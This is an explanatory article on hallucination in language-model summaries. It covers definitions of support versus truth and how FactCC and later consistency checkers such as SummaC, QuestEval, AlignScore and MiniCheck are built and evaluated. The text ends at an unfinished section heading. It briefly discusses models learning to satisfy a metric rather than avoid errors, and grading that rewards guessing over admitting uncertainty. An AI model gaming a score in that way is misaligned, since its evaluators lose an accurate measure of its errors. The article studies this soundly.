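# Training language models against unsupported content, and measuring whether it works

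## What counts as unsupported content

People use language models to condense long documents and to answer questions from passages retrieved by a search system. In both tasks, the output should rest on the text the model is given, called the source, but often it does not. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) includes a machine summary of a royal news story in which "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". In the source, the duchess was due to give birth and George was about to become an older brother. Across three summarisation systems, Falke and colleagues found such errors in 8% to 26% of summaries. Newer models still make such errors. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) judged about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries unfaithful to the source, and 32% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

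Researchers also call unsupported content hallucination. They have built automatic scores to detect it and training methods to prevent it, and they usually judge the training methods by the scores. A better score can therefore mean that a model makes fewer unsupported statements, or only that it has learned to make ones the score misses. Telling which has happened requires knowing what the score should count.

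### Support and truth

The unit of checking is the claim, a single statement that a reader can check on its own. Many methods treat each sentence as one claim. A text is factually consistent, or faithful, when its source supports every claim in it. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the FactCC checker, treats support as entailment, meaning that a reader who accepts the source should accept the claim too. Natural language inference (NLI) models classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the first text neither entails nor contradicts the second. In a summary, a neutral claim counts as unsupported, as a contradicted one does. Falke and colleagues told their annotators to mark a sentence incorrect if it contradicted the article or contained information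 absent from it, and one incorrect sentence made the whole summary incorrect.

Content can be supported even if its source is wrong. Factuality, the agreement of a text with the facts of the world, is a separate property, so a text can be supported but false, or unsupported but true. Three of the four cases below come from a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London and from machine summaries of it, which Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) use in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. The supported but false case is imaginary, since it needs a source with a mistake in it.

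| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Source supports it** | Goldsmith won 70% of the votes cast in the primary | A vote count copied exactly from a misprint in the article |
| **Source does not support it** | The mayoral election is in 2016 (the article gives no year) | The candidate is "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" |

A consistency score should pass the top row and fail the bottom one. A fact-checker goes by columns.

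Maynez and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on whether a summary may add true information that isn't in the document. They defend additions that are correct given the document and background knowledge. The question made little difference in their data, because most unsupported material was also wrong. Of 500 summaries from their best system, 73.1% contained something unsupported, and only 7.8% were unsupported but true. The 7.8% figure is on the low side, because all three annotators had to agree that a summary was true, and one false detail disqualified it. The summary that correctly added "2016", for example, would not have counted because it also misnamed Goldsmith.

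### Distortions and additions

Maynez and colleagues also introduced the usual division of unsupported content into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, based on where the material comes from. Intrinsic errors distort what is in the source. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both the office and Khan, but does not describe him as a former mayor. Extrinsic errors add material that is not in the source, such as the "Nigel" in another system's "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

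Later surveys define intrinsic and extrinsic errors differently. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, call an error intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use much the same definitions and add that extrinsic content is often true. The claim that Khan had once been mayor is one of the original examples of an intrinsic error, but it is extrinsic under the later definition because the article never rules it out. Two papers that report rates of intrinsic error may therefore not be counting the same thing.

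*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), a paper on training summarisers with deliberately wrong examples, contains a harder case for these definitions. A summariser built on the pretrained model BART wrote of "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The article contained neither the first name nor that opponent, and only the first name is correct. Under a strict reading of consistency, both fail, and both are extrinsic. Cao and Wang classed "Wayne" as world knowledge, a separate category for content that is missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia. They reserved "extrinsic error" for additions that Wikipedia could not confirm.

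The model also gave "Wayne" a probability of 0.92 but the first token of "Manchester City" only 0.10, and Cao and Wang saw the same tendency across the proper nouns and numbers in their annotated summaries. High confidence is therefore some evidence that an addition is true, but no evidence that the source supports it.

### Inferences that the source leaves to the reader

Maynez and colleagues exempt anything a reader can infer from the document, but what a reader can infer depends on what they already know. Suppose an article mentions Barack Obama and, elsewhere, the office of the President of the United States, without connecting the two. They use "President Obama" in a summary of such an article as an example of an intrinsic hallucination, although most readers would accept it.

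Ding and colleagues tried to define the boundary between supported and unsupported content by logical entailment. Let D be the document and E outside knowledge, excluding knowledge of the language itself. A sentence is supported if D alone entails it. The support is explicit if each event, relation or state in the sentence has an equivalent in D, and implicit if the reader must make an inference. A sentence is contradicting if D entails its negation, and fabricated if it neither contradicts D nor follows from D and E together. The remaining category, "out-dependent", is a grey area for sentences that follow from D and E together but not from D alone. In their example, a golf article says that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest man to wear a green jacket and later collected a sixth, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The summary is correct, but only someone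 who knows what the green jacket is can verify it. "President Obama" and "Wayne" are also out-dependent.

In 2,044 summary sentences from a range of models, the annotators found 74% supported, about 15% contradicting or fabricated, and 9% out-dependent. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were plainly unfaithful and another 16% were uncertain, nearly all of them out-dependent. Its error rate on this benchmark is therefore 22% if the uncertain sentences count as errors and 6% if they don't. Unsupported content from the weaker models of 2020 was nearly always wrong, but a model that knows a great deal can add facts that are true even though the source doesn't support them.

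### What cross-entropy training leaves alone

A summariser ordinarily learns from pairs of a source x and a human-written reference summary y. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source and the reference so far. Cross-entropy training adjusts the model to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x),

which amounts to raising the probability of each word in the reference. Support from the source appears nowhere in the formula. It enters only if the references happen to have it.

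Many reference summaries contain content that their source articles don't support. XSum, a standard dataset, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, each of which is the introductory sentence that a journalist wrote for the article. That sentence can include facts that the body doesn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine 500 of these references and found unsupported words in 76.9% of them, mostly extrinsic. The four systems they tested, all trained on XSum, had learned to imitate the references in this respect, producing unsupported words in 73.1% to 79.3% of their summaries. Bad references don't explain all the errors, though, since intrinsic errors occurred in 7.4% of the references and in 16.9% to 19.9% of the machine summaries.

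Even if every reference were perfect, the loss would include no examples of wrong text. One reference in *CLIFF* describes an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire". If a model gives "Flintshire" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is −ln 0.5, about 0.69, whether the rest of the probability is on "Wales", which would be correct, or on "Nottinghamshire", which would not. Training lowers the probability of both alternatives without treating "Nottinghamshire" as worse. Cao and Wang start from the observation that a model can become very good at predicting references without learning to distinguish them from similar texts that contain errors.

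### Guessing and abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, go further and argue that pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns the distribution of a large body of text, produces some errors even when that text contains none. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task: sorting statements into valid and invalid, when half are valid training examples and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one labels as valid whatever it finds probable enough. The model's rate of generated errors is then bounded from below:

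error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so their ratio is tiny. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model places on the statements labelled valid and the probability the training data places on them. Cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss. The model will therefore generate false statements where it cannot tell true statements from false ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

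The bound holds for a calibrated pretrained model. A system that answered "I don't know" to everything outside a small database would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues think grading is why later training does not push models further toward abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake, which is nine points at t = 0.9. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1−p)t/(1−t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. Changing the incentives in training also has some support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility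 Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

This argument is mainly about answers that a model gives from memory, without a source. "Hallucination" here means a plausible falsehood, so "Wayne" would count as valid and an exact copy of a misprint would count as an error. The birthday mechanism also explains much less when the model is given a document that contains the birthday. The point about grading still applies when a model can search, as Kalai and colleagues note, because grading still rewards guessing when the search fails to turn up the answer.

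### How far human judges agree

Any consistency score must be tested against human labels, but people disagree about what counts as supported. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most sentences are supported, so two careless annotators who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time.

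Kryściński and colleagues gave up on crowdsourced labels as too unreliable. They report that Falke and colleagues needed 12 annotations per example to reach a kappa of 0.75. The original results are less discouraging. Falke and colleagues collected 14 crowd labels for each of 140 summary sentences, merged them with a statistical model that weights workers by reliability, and compared the result with expert labels from two annotators in their own lab. Agreement was already substantial with three workers and levelled off at nine, with a kappa of 0.74. These figures measure how well the pooled crowd labels matched the expert labels, not how well individual workers agreed with each other.

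Cao and Wang's figures do compare individual annotators. Their two annotators were highly experienced and met after every 50 examples to resolve disagreements, but still reached a kappa of only 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset whose summaries stay closer to the article's wording. The human evaluation in *FEQA* (2020) likewise found lower agreement on the more abstractive XSum summaries. Maynez and colleagues, however, got 0.67 to 0.73 on XSum from trained annotators after two pilot rounds. Their annotators made a simpler judgement, with no separate category for world knowledge, and the systems in that study made more errors. Either difference could account for some of the gap. At a kappa of 0.35, a new method's gain of two or three points may be due to who did the labelling.

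Annotators may also apply a more lenient rule than the definition. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence, then tested whether the existing label for the whole summary correlated better with the lowest verdict, which is the strict rule, or with the average. The average correlated better for all five judges on two benchmarks, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on the other two. HaluEval is weak evidence about people, since Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator. AggreFact-Other is stronger evidence. All five judges rejected at least one sentence in 40% of its summaries labelled "faithful", and when a human annotator reviewed 28 of the rejected sentences, 22 were unfaithful. A metric can rank higher on such labels by accepting an otherwise good summary with one bad sentence, and a model trained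 on them may become lenient in the same way.

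## How FactCC scores a summary

Human labels are expensive and annotators often disagree, so in 2019 nobody had enough labels to train a checker for summaries. Kryściński and colleagues instead made training examples by taking sentences from news articles and using rules to introduce errors into copies. They then trained a classifier, FactCC, to tell the sentences with errors from the correct ones. Several later papers on improving summarisers reported FactCC scores.

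The rules came from examining the errors that summarisers made at the time. Most involved names, numbers or pronouns, while errors of negation and common sense were rarer. The summarisers stayed close to the article and mostly reworded single sentences, so building the training examples from single sentences seemed reasonable. FactCC checks each summary sentence against the whole article, because the sentence may merge several passages or contain a "he" identified only in an earlier paragraph.

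### Making the training data

A program samples a random sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article. That sentence becomes a claim labelled "consistent", since the article contains it word for word. Google's translation service then translates the claim into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. The program labels the resulting paraphrase "consistent" too.

Each consistent claim then goes through four rules that change its meaning, and every result gets the label "inconsistent":

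- An entity swap replaces a name in the claim with another name from the same article.
- A number swap does the same with dates and other numbers.
- A pronoun swap exchanges one pronoun for another of the same grammatical kind, such as "his" for "her".
- Negation adds "not" after an auxiliary verb, or removes it if it is already there.

Finally, the program adds noise to all the examples by duplicating or deleting words at random. The label stays the same, so that FactCC learns not to treat a repeated word in a machine-written summary as a factual error.

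The table shows one sentence, slightly shortened, at each of these steps. The back-translation is the one Kryściński and colleagues published, and the later rows show their rules applied to the same sentence.

| Step | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled sentence | Sheriff Lee Baca has now decided to recall some 200 badges his department gave out | consistent |
| Back-translation | Lee Baca has now decided to recall about 200 badges issued by his department | consistent |
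| Entity swap | Sheriff U.S. has now decided to recall some 200 badges … | inconsistent |
| Number swap | Sheriff Lee Baca has now decided to recall some three badges … | inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | … some 200 badges her department gave out | inconsistent |
| Negation | Sheriff Lee Baca hasn't now decided to recall … | inconsistent |
| Noise | … has now decided to to recall … | unchanged |

The rule treats the names of people, places and institutions as one group, so it allows odd results such as "Sheriff U.S." One of the published examples turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

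This procedure produced 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them inconsistent, without any human labelling. Kryściński and colleagues used them to fine-tune BERT, a pretrained language model that Google had released the year before. BERT reads the article and the claim together as one sequence, and a single added layer converts its output into a probability that the claim is consistent. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the end of a typical CNN or Daily Mail article doesn't fit. *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives their average lengths as 760 and 653 words respectively.

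### Results on real summaries

To test FactCC on real errors, the authors themselves labelled sentences from ten summarisation systems, 931 for development and 503 for the final test. On the test sentences, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74.15%, where guessing gives 50%, and an F1 score of 0.51. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that are inconsistent) and recall (the share of inconsistent sentences that the checker flags).

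The first figure looks respectable and the second looks poor. Both can be right because errors are rare in this data. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, report that 85% of FactCC's labelled sentences are consistent. Suppose that 62 of the 503 test sentences are inconsistent, and that FactCC flags 36 of those along with 43 of the 441 consistent ones. It is then right about 58% of the inconsistent sentences and 90% of the consistent ones, and the mean of the two is 74%. But only 36 of its 79 flags are correct, and it has missed 26 errors, so

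F1 = 2 × 36 / (2 × 36 + 43 + 26) = 0.51.

These counts reproduce both published figures almost exactly. They imply that more than half of FactCC's alarms are false and that its ordinary accuracy is 86%, slightly below the 88% a checker would get by approving everything. The test also contains so few errors that catching one more would raise balanced accuracy by 0.8 points.

Kryściński and colleagues compared FactCC with the same BERT model trained on two existing datasets: MNLI, which contains sentence pairs labelled for entailment, and FEVER, which contains claims to check against Wikipedia. These classifiers scored only 51.51% and 52.07%, with F1 scores below 0.09, so they flagged hardly any of the errors. The test was hard for them because they had learned mostly from short texts and now had to read whole articles. They had also never seen claims that the source leaves open, because the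 researchers had removed all neutral examples to match FactCC's two labels.

The length of the source text seems to have mattered a good deal. In another experiment, from Falke and colleagues, a model receives one article sentence and two summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and should give the correct one the higher probability. FactCC ranked 30.0% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier NLI model and 50% for guessing. The NLI model was nearly as good as FactCC when the source was a single sentence instead of an article. Laban and colleagues later showed that splitting the article into sentences first makes NLI models work much better on summaries.

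### Highlighting the evidence

A second version, FactCCX, also marks the passage in the article relevant to the claim and the words in the claim that look wrong. Its training data needed no extra labeling, because the program that made the examples had recorded where each sentence came from and which words it had changed. In one test case, the summary says that "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren". Moore was a publicist, and the person at home was the blues musician B.B. King. FactCCX correctly rejected the claim. Adding the highlights lowered balanced accuracy only slightly, to 72.88%.

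Crowd workers evaluated the highlights on 100 sentences, half of them inconsistent. Workers rated the article highlights at least somewhat helpful in about 92% of responses, and the claim highlights in 81%. Because seeing the highlights could sway these ratings, other workers marked the relevant words without seeing any highlights. In about 65% of cases, the model's highlight lay entirely within the words the worker had marked.

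With highlights, workers took 178 seconds per sentence instead of 225, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low. The rise doesn't show that workers were right more often, because they may have agreed by following the same highlights. Comparing their accuracy with and without highlights would have shown whether they were, but the experiment measured only speed and agreement.

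### From sentence verdicts to a system's score

FactCC gives a probability for one sentence, whereas papers usually want a number for a whole summary or a whole system. There are several ways to get from one to the other. One can average the probabilities, count the share of sentences above 0.5, or pass a summary only if every sentence passes. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in these two invented three-sentence summaries:

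| Sentence probabilities | Mean probability | Share that pass | Every sentence must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 |

A system's score is then the average over its summaries. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues, 2020) averages FactCC's probabilities, while *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) averages its yes-or-no verdicts.

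Zhu and colleagues also retrained FactCC, once for each dataset, because they found that it got worse when trained on one dataset and applied to another. For their consistent examples they used reference summaries and back-translations of them, not article sentences. Dong and colleagues kept the original classifier and scored by sentence. The results, as percentages, show what these choices do:

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
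|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, three or four systems | 74 to 81 | 23 to 24 |
| Zhu and colleagues, four or five systems | 84 to 88 | 78 to 83 |
| Cao and Wang, BART and PEGASUS | 44 to 49 | 24 to 25 |

The summariser Bottom-Up appears in both of the top two rows. On CNN/DailyMail, Dong and colleagues report a score of 74 for it and Zhu and colleagues report 84, a bigger difference than most training methods are reported to make.

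On XSum the gap is more than fifty points, and the choice of consistent examples probably explains much of it. A checker trained to accept XSum's references also learns to accept the unsupported material in them. The retrained version gave an XSum summariser called TConvS2S a score of 79.8, but Pagnoni and colleagues' annotators found a factual error in 89.8% of 250 summaries from the same system. The retrained version did do better than the original on Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs, which come from CNN/DailyMail, misordering 26.8% of them.

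The bottom row is also odd, because BART and PEGASUS are stronger than the systems above them, yet they score far lower on CNN/DailyMail and about the same as Dong and colleagues' systems on XSum. Cao and Wang may have failed a summary if any sentence in it failed. That would lower scores on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries have about three sentences, but not on XSum, where they have one. If each sentence passes 79% of the time, all three pass about 49% of the time. Whatever the reason, FactCC scores are comparable only within a paper, or between papers that used the same classifier and the same rule.

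### What the rules leave out

Because people wrote FactCC's training data as a set of rules, one can predict many of its mistakes from those rules.

Every consistent example is an article sentence or a close paraphrase of one. The back-translated claim about the sheriff, for example, still shares most of its words with the original. FactCC has no examples of a correct sentence that condenses three paragraphs into new wording, so it probably rejects many such sentences. The low scores it gives XSum summaries, which depart furthest from the article's wording, fit this but don't prove it, since those summaries also contain many real errors.

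The inconsistent examples are also narrow, because every swapped name or number comes from the article itself. They therefore resemble intrinsic errors and contain no invented names or events. But in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined several sets of annotations and found that extrinsic errors, which add content that isn't in the article, made up about half of the errors on CNN/DailyMail and about 70% of those on XSum.

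The artificial errors are also too easy to spot. Cao and Wang point out that the entity swaps ignore the type of name, as in "coach Bordeaux", whereas *CLIFF*'s own swaps replace a person only with a person and a place only with a place. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) tested whether language models give a correct XSum summary a higher probability than a wrong one. Models from GPT-2 XL to OPT-175B preferred the correct summary at least 96% of the time when the wrong one was a FactCC-style corruption, but less than half of the time when a summarisation model had written the wrong one. A classifier can therefore do well on FactCC's training data by learning to recognise clumsy edits, which is little help with fluent mistakes. Huang and colleagues similarly object that rules cannot simulate every kind of error and that neither article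 sentences nor references resemble what summarisers write.

FactCC checks each sentence of a summary separately, so it cannot detect that two sentences put events in the wrong order, or that "she" refers to someone the summary never introduced. Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that violated common sense. Such errors are easy for a person to spot but hard to generate by rule.

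### Tests on other people's annotations

Cao and Wang had annotators mark the wrong words in 600 summaries by BART and PEGASUS, then measured how well automatic scores correlated with the errors. A good score should fall as errors increase, so the ideal correlation is −1. For comparison, they included QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers found in the article and the summary, and ROUGE-1, which counts only the words shared with the reference summary.

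| Correlation with | FactCC | QuestEval | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words in error, XSum | −0.02 | −0.43 | −0.16 |
| Share of words in error, CNN/DailyMail | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| Number of errors, XSum | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Number of errors, CNN/DailyMail | −0.12 | −0.29 | −0.06 |

On XSum, FactCC's score has essentially no correlation with the share of a summary that is wrong, and even ROUGE-1 does better. This comparison is a little unfair because FactCC was trained to detect whether a sentence contains an error, not how many words the error covers. Its score correlates weakly with the number of errors, which is a better match for that task, but QuestEval does much better in all four rows. The annotators' modest agreement lowers every correlation in the table, but it doesn't explain the gap between FactCC and QuestEval, since both were tested on the same labels.

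The near-zero correlation suggests that FactCC often rejects the wrong XSum summaries, even though its low average seems reasonable for an unreliable system. FactCC passes about 24% of BART's XSum summaries, and Cao and Wang's annotators found extrinsic errors alone in 58.7% of them.

The FRANK benchmark, by Pagnoni and colleagues, gives a somewhat better picture. It contains 2,250 summaries from older and newer systems, with each sentence labelled by the type of error it contains, if any. Summaries on XSum are worse than those on CNN/DailyMail, so a metric could appear to detect errors just by scoring XSum summaries lower. To prevent this, Pagnoni and colleagues removed the average effect of each system and dataset from both the metric's scores and the human judgements before correlating them.

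FactCC's correlation was then 0.20 overall, the highest of the five factuality metrics tested. BERTScore, a general measure of how similar texts are in meaning, did better at 0.27. Correlating ranks instead of raw values puts FactCC first, at 0.30. Its raw correlation was 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail, the source of its training data, but only 0.07 on XSum.

The error labels let us check the predictions from the rules directly. FactCC was the best metric at detecting errors about who did what, when and where, the errors that swaps and negations imitate. Its scores were nearly uncorrelated with errors that span sentences, such as pronouns with nothing to refer to. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that simple pronoun swaps are not enough to teach a model about these errors. The prediction about invented content has mixed support. FactCC did detect some errors in the category for content missing from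 the article, but this category also includes sentences too ungrammatical to mean anything. Pagnoni and colleagues suspect that invented content explains FactCC's poor result on XSum.

Laban and colleagues tested FactCC on six annotated datasets, setting its cut-off for each one on separate examples from that dataset. Its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on its own test sentences, close to the original result, but 59.4% on FRANK and 57.6% on XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues. The average over the six was 62.8%. FactCC therefore loses most of its advantage over guessing on the other datasets.

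Some of the loss may come from the age of the summarisers. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark, AggreFact, from nine annotated datasets and sorted the summaries by the generation of the system that wrote them. They didn't test the FactCC classifier, but they included its 503 test sentences, all of which fall in the oldest group. On CNN/DailyMail, the metrics they tested scored about ten points lower in balanced accuracy on summaries from the newest systems (BART, PEGASUS and T5) than on those from the oldest. One of these metrics, SummaC-Conv, scored 89.1% on FactCC's test sentences and 70.3% on summaries from the newest systems, so FactCC's original 74% is a result on relatively easy material.

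### What remains in use

By 2024, at least some comparisons of checkers no longer included FactCC. *FIZZ* (2024), which introduced a newer checker, compares a dozen existing methods on AggreFact's newest summaries, but not FactCC. FactCC's data has stayed in use longer than its classifier. AggreFact includes the test sentences, and SummaC-Conv used 10,000 of the synthetic examples to learn how to combine its sentence scores.

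Throughout the older literature on training summarisers, researchers also used FactCC to score their systems, choose among candidate summaries and supply deliberately wrong examples. In those papers, a gain of a few FactCC points on XSum is very weak evidence of fewer errors. A gain on CNN/DailyMail is somewhat stronger evidence, especially if the errors are wrong names and numbers, but it still needs support from another metric or from human readers.

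## Other ways to score support

FactCC reads a whole article and one summary sentence, then outputs a single probability that the article supports the sentence. Later metrics compare sentences in pairs, generate questions, split a text into smaller claims, or use a large language model as the judge. Most of them compare a text with its source. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore instead check claims against evidence from Wikipedia or the web, so they measure factuality.

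An invented news item makes the differences easier to see:

> Harwick Council voted on Monday to close the town's swimming pool. The pool opened in 1974 and needs £2 million of repairs. Councillor Ann Reid proposed the closure, and Councillor Tom Hale voted against it.

Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Harwick Council voted to close a swimming pool that opened in 1974. Tom Hale proposed the closure. A new leisure centre will replace the pool.

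The sentence about the vote is correct, but confirming it takes two sentences of the source. The sentence about Hale contains an intrinsic error, because Reid made the proposal. The mention of the leisure centre is an extrinsic error. The scores for this example are illustrative and don't come from real models.

### Comparing sentences in pairs

Laban and colleagues built SummaC from ordinary NLI models. It splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair, with a source sentence as the premise and a summary sentence as the hypothesis. For the pool summary, the probabilities of entailment might be:

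| Source sentence | Vote and 1974 | Hale proposed it | Leisure centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The pool opened in 1974 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Reid proposed, Hale opposed | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.40** | **0.11** | **0.03** |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest value in each column and averages them, which gives 0.18 here. Comparing that average with a cut-off tuned on labelled examples gives the verdict.

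Laban and colleagues report a case in which splitting the texts into sentences helped. Given a whole document and a three-sentence summary, their NLI model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91, although the document did not support the last sentence. When the model scored each summary sentence against each document sentence, the highest entailment probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average dropped to 0.67, and the 0.04 identified the unsupported sentence. Averaging still hides errors in longer summaries, since nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89.

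SummaC-Conv replaces the maximum with a learned rule. For each summary sentence, it counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 bands of entailment probability and learns a weight for each band, so one stray high value matters less. SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy over six datasets, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS.

How much splitting helps depends on the NLI model's training data. With a model trained only on MNLI, SummaC-ZS scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset built from small edits to Wikipedia, it scored 72.1% on both.

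Splitting the source can also lower the scores of correct sentences. The correct sentence about the vote gets only 0.40, because no single source sentence establishes both the vote and the date. Laban and colleagues call this sentence fusion. They tried splitting the source into two-sentence blocks, which would fix the pool example, but this raised SummaC-Conv's average by only 0.3 points. Pairing neighbouring sentences can't help when the evidence is several paragraphs apart.

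### Generating questions

As Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) describe in *QuestEval*, their metric picks out the nouns and names in a summary, and a language model writes a question for each one. A second model answers the question from the source. If it can't recover the expected answer even from the summary, QuestEval drops the question. Four questions are enough for the pool summary:

| Question | Answer in the summary | Answer in the source | Overlap |
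|---|---|---|---|
| Who voted to close a pool? | Harwick Council | Harwick Council | 1 |
| When did the pool open? | 1974 | 1974 | 1 |
| Who proposed the closure? | Tom Hale | Ann Reid | 0 |
| What will replace the pool? | a leisure centre | none | 0 |

Precision is the average overlap between the words of the two answers, here 2/4 = 0.5.

For recall, QuestEval generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary contains an answer. Each question q has a weight W(q), the estimated probability that a human-written summary would answer it:

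recall = Σ W(q) × (probability that the summary answers q) / Σ W(q).

Suppose the source yields five questions: what the council voted to close (weight 0.9), what the repairs cost (0.8), who proposed the closure (0.5), when the pool opened (0.4) and who voted against closing it (0.4). The summary has an answer to the questions about the vote, the proposer and the date, so recall is 1.8/3.0 = 0.6. QuestEval's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

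2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.55.

The summary names the wrong proposer, yet the question still counts as answered in the recall score. Scialom and colleagues accept this because word overlap would give "ACL" a score of zero when the expected answer is "Association for Computational Linguistics". They still use overlap for precision, since a consistency check has to detect wrong answers.

The harmonic mean also rewards coverage. If the summary said only that Harwick Council had voted to close the town's swimming pool, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.9/3.0 = 0.3, so its score would be 0.46, lower than that of the longer summary with two errors. This ranking may be reasonable in a general measure of summary quality, but not in a measure of unsupported content.

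The published results support this. On summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, precision alone correlated at 0.47 with human ratings of consistency, while the full score correlated at 0.42. On XSum summaries the figures were 0.33 and 0.29. The full score did better on relevance, at 0.39 against 0.22. Precision alone is therefore the better score for measuring only whether a summary is consistent.

The answers are nouns and names, so a wrong verb or a missing "not" affects precision only if it changes the answer to some question. QuestEval is also slow. Laban and colleagues timed it at 23 documents a minute, compared with more than 430 for SummaC and 13,900 for FactCC on the same hardware. Speed matters if the score is used to guide training, which may require scoring many thousands of summaries.

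### Training a checker on better data

AlignScore and MiniCheck return to FactCC's approach of training a classifier specifically to judge support. Yuheng Zha and colleagues introduced AlignScore in 2023. They trained it on 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification, all recast as deciding whether one text supports another. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages those scores.

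The whole pool article fits in one chunk, so AlignScore could combine the vote with the date. If it gave the three summary sentences 0.95, 0.12 and 0.04, the average would be 0.37. In a long report, two facts that belong together may still end up in different chunks.

*MiniCheck* (2024) uses synthetic errors, as FactCC does, but generates them with GPT-4 instead of a set of rules. In one procedure, GPT-4 breaks a claim into separate facts, writes pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, and composes a document around them. Removing one sentence of a pair leaves a document that no longer supports the claim, although most of the wording still matches. In the pool example, this would be like deleting "opened in 1974" from the article and labelling the summary's sentence about the vote unsupported. A classifier cannot get such examples right by looking for clumsy edits,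 because the claim has not been edited.

The best model in *MiniCheck*, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about a four-hundredth of the cost. It checks one claim at a time, and the user decides how to combine the verdicts. A correct checker would pass one of the three sentences in the pool summary. It would need added context for a sentence such as "It opened in 1974", which nobody can check without knowing what "it" is.

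*MiniCheck* also introduced the benchmark LLM-AggreFact, which now combines 11 datasets of claims, documents and expert labels. It covers answers to questions as well as summaries, and most of the text comes from large language models. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the best checker is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs. It was trained on synthetic data from the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 scored higher than the GPT-4 variants.

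All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The ranking is good evidence that a small specialised checker could compete with the best general models of that time, but it doesn't show whether one still can. Cost is still a reason to use a small checker. Running the benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 but as little as $1 with a small model on one's own hardware, and checking a response sentence by sentence can cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

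Scores on LLM-AggreFact are not comparable with SummaC's 74.4%, because Laban and colleagues tuned a separate cut-off for each dataset and LLM-AggreFact does not.

### Splitting a text into claims

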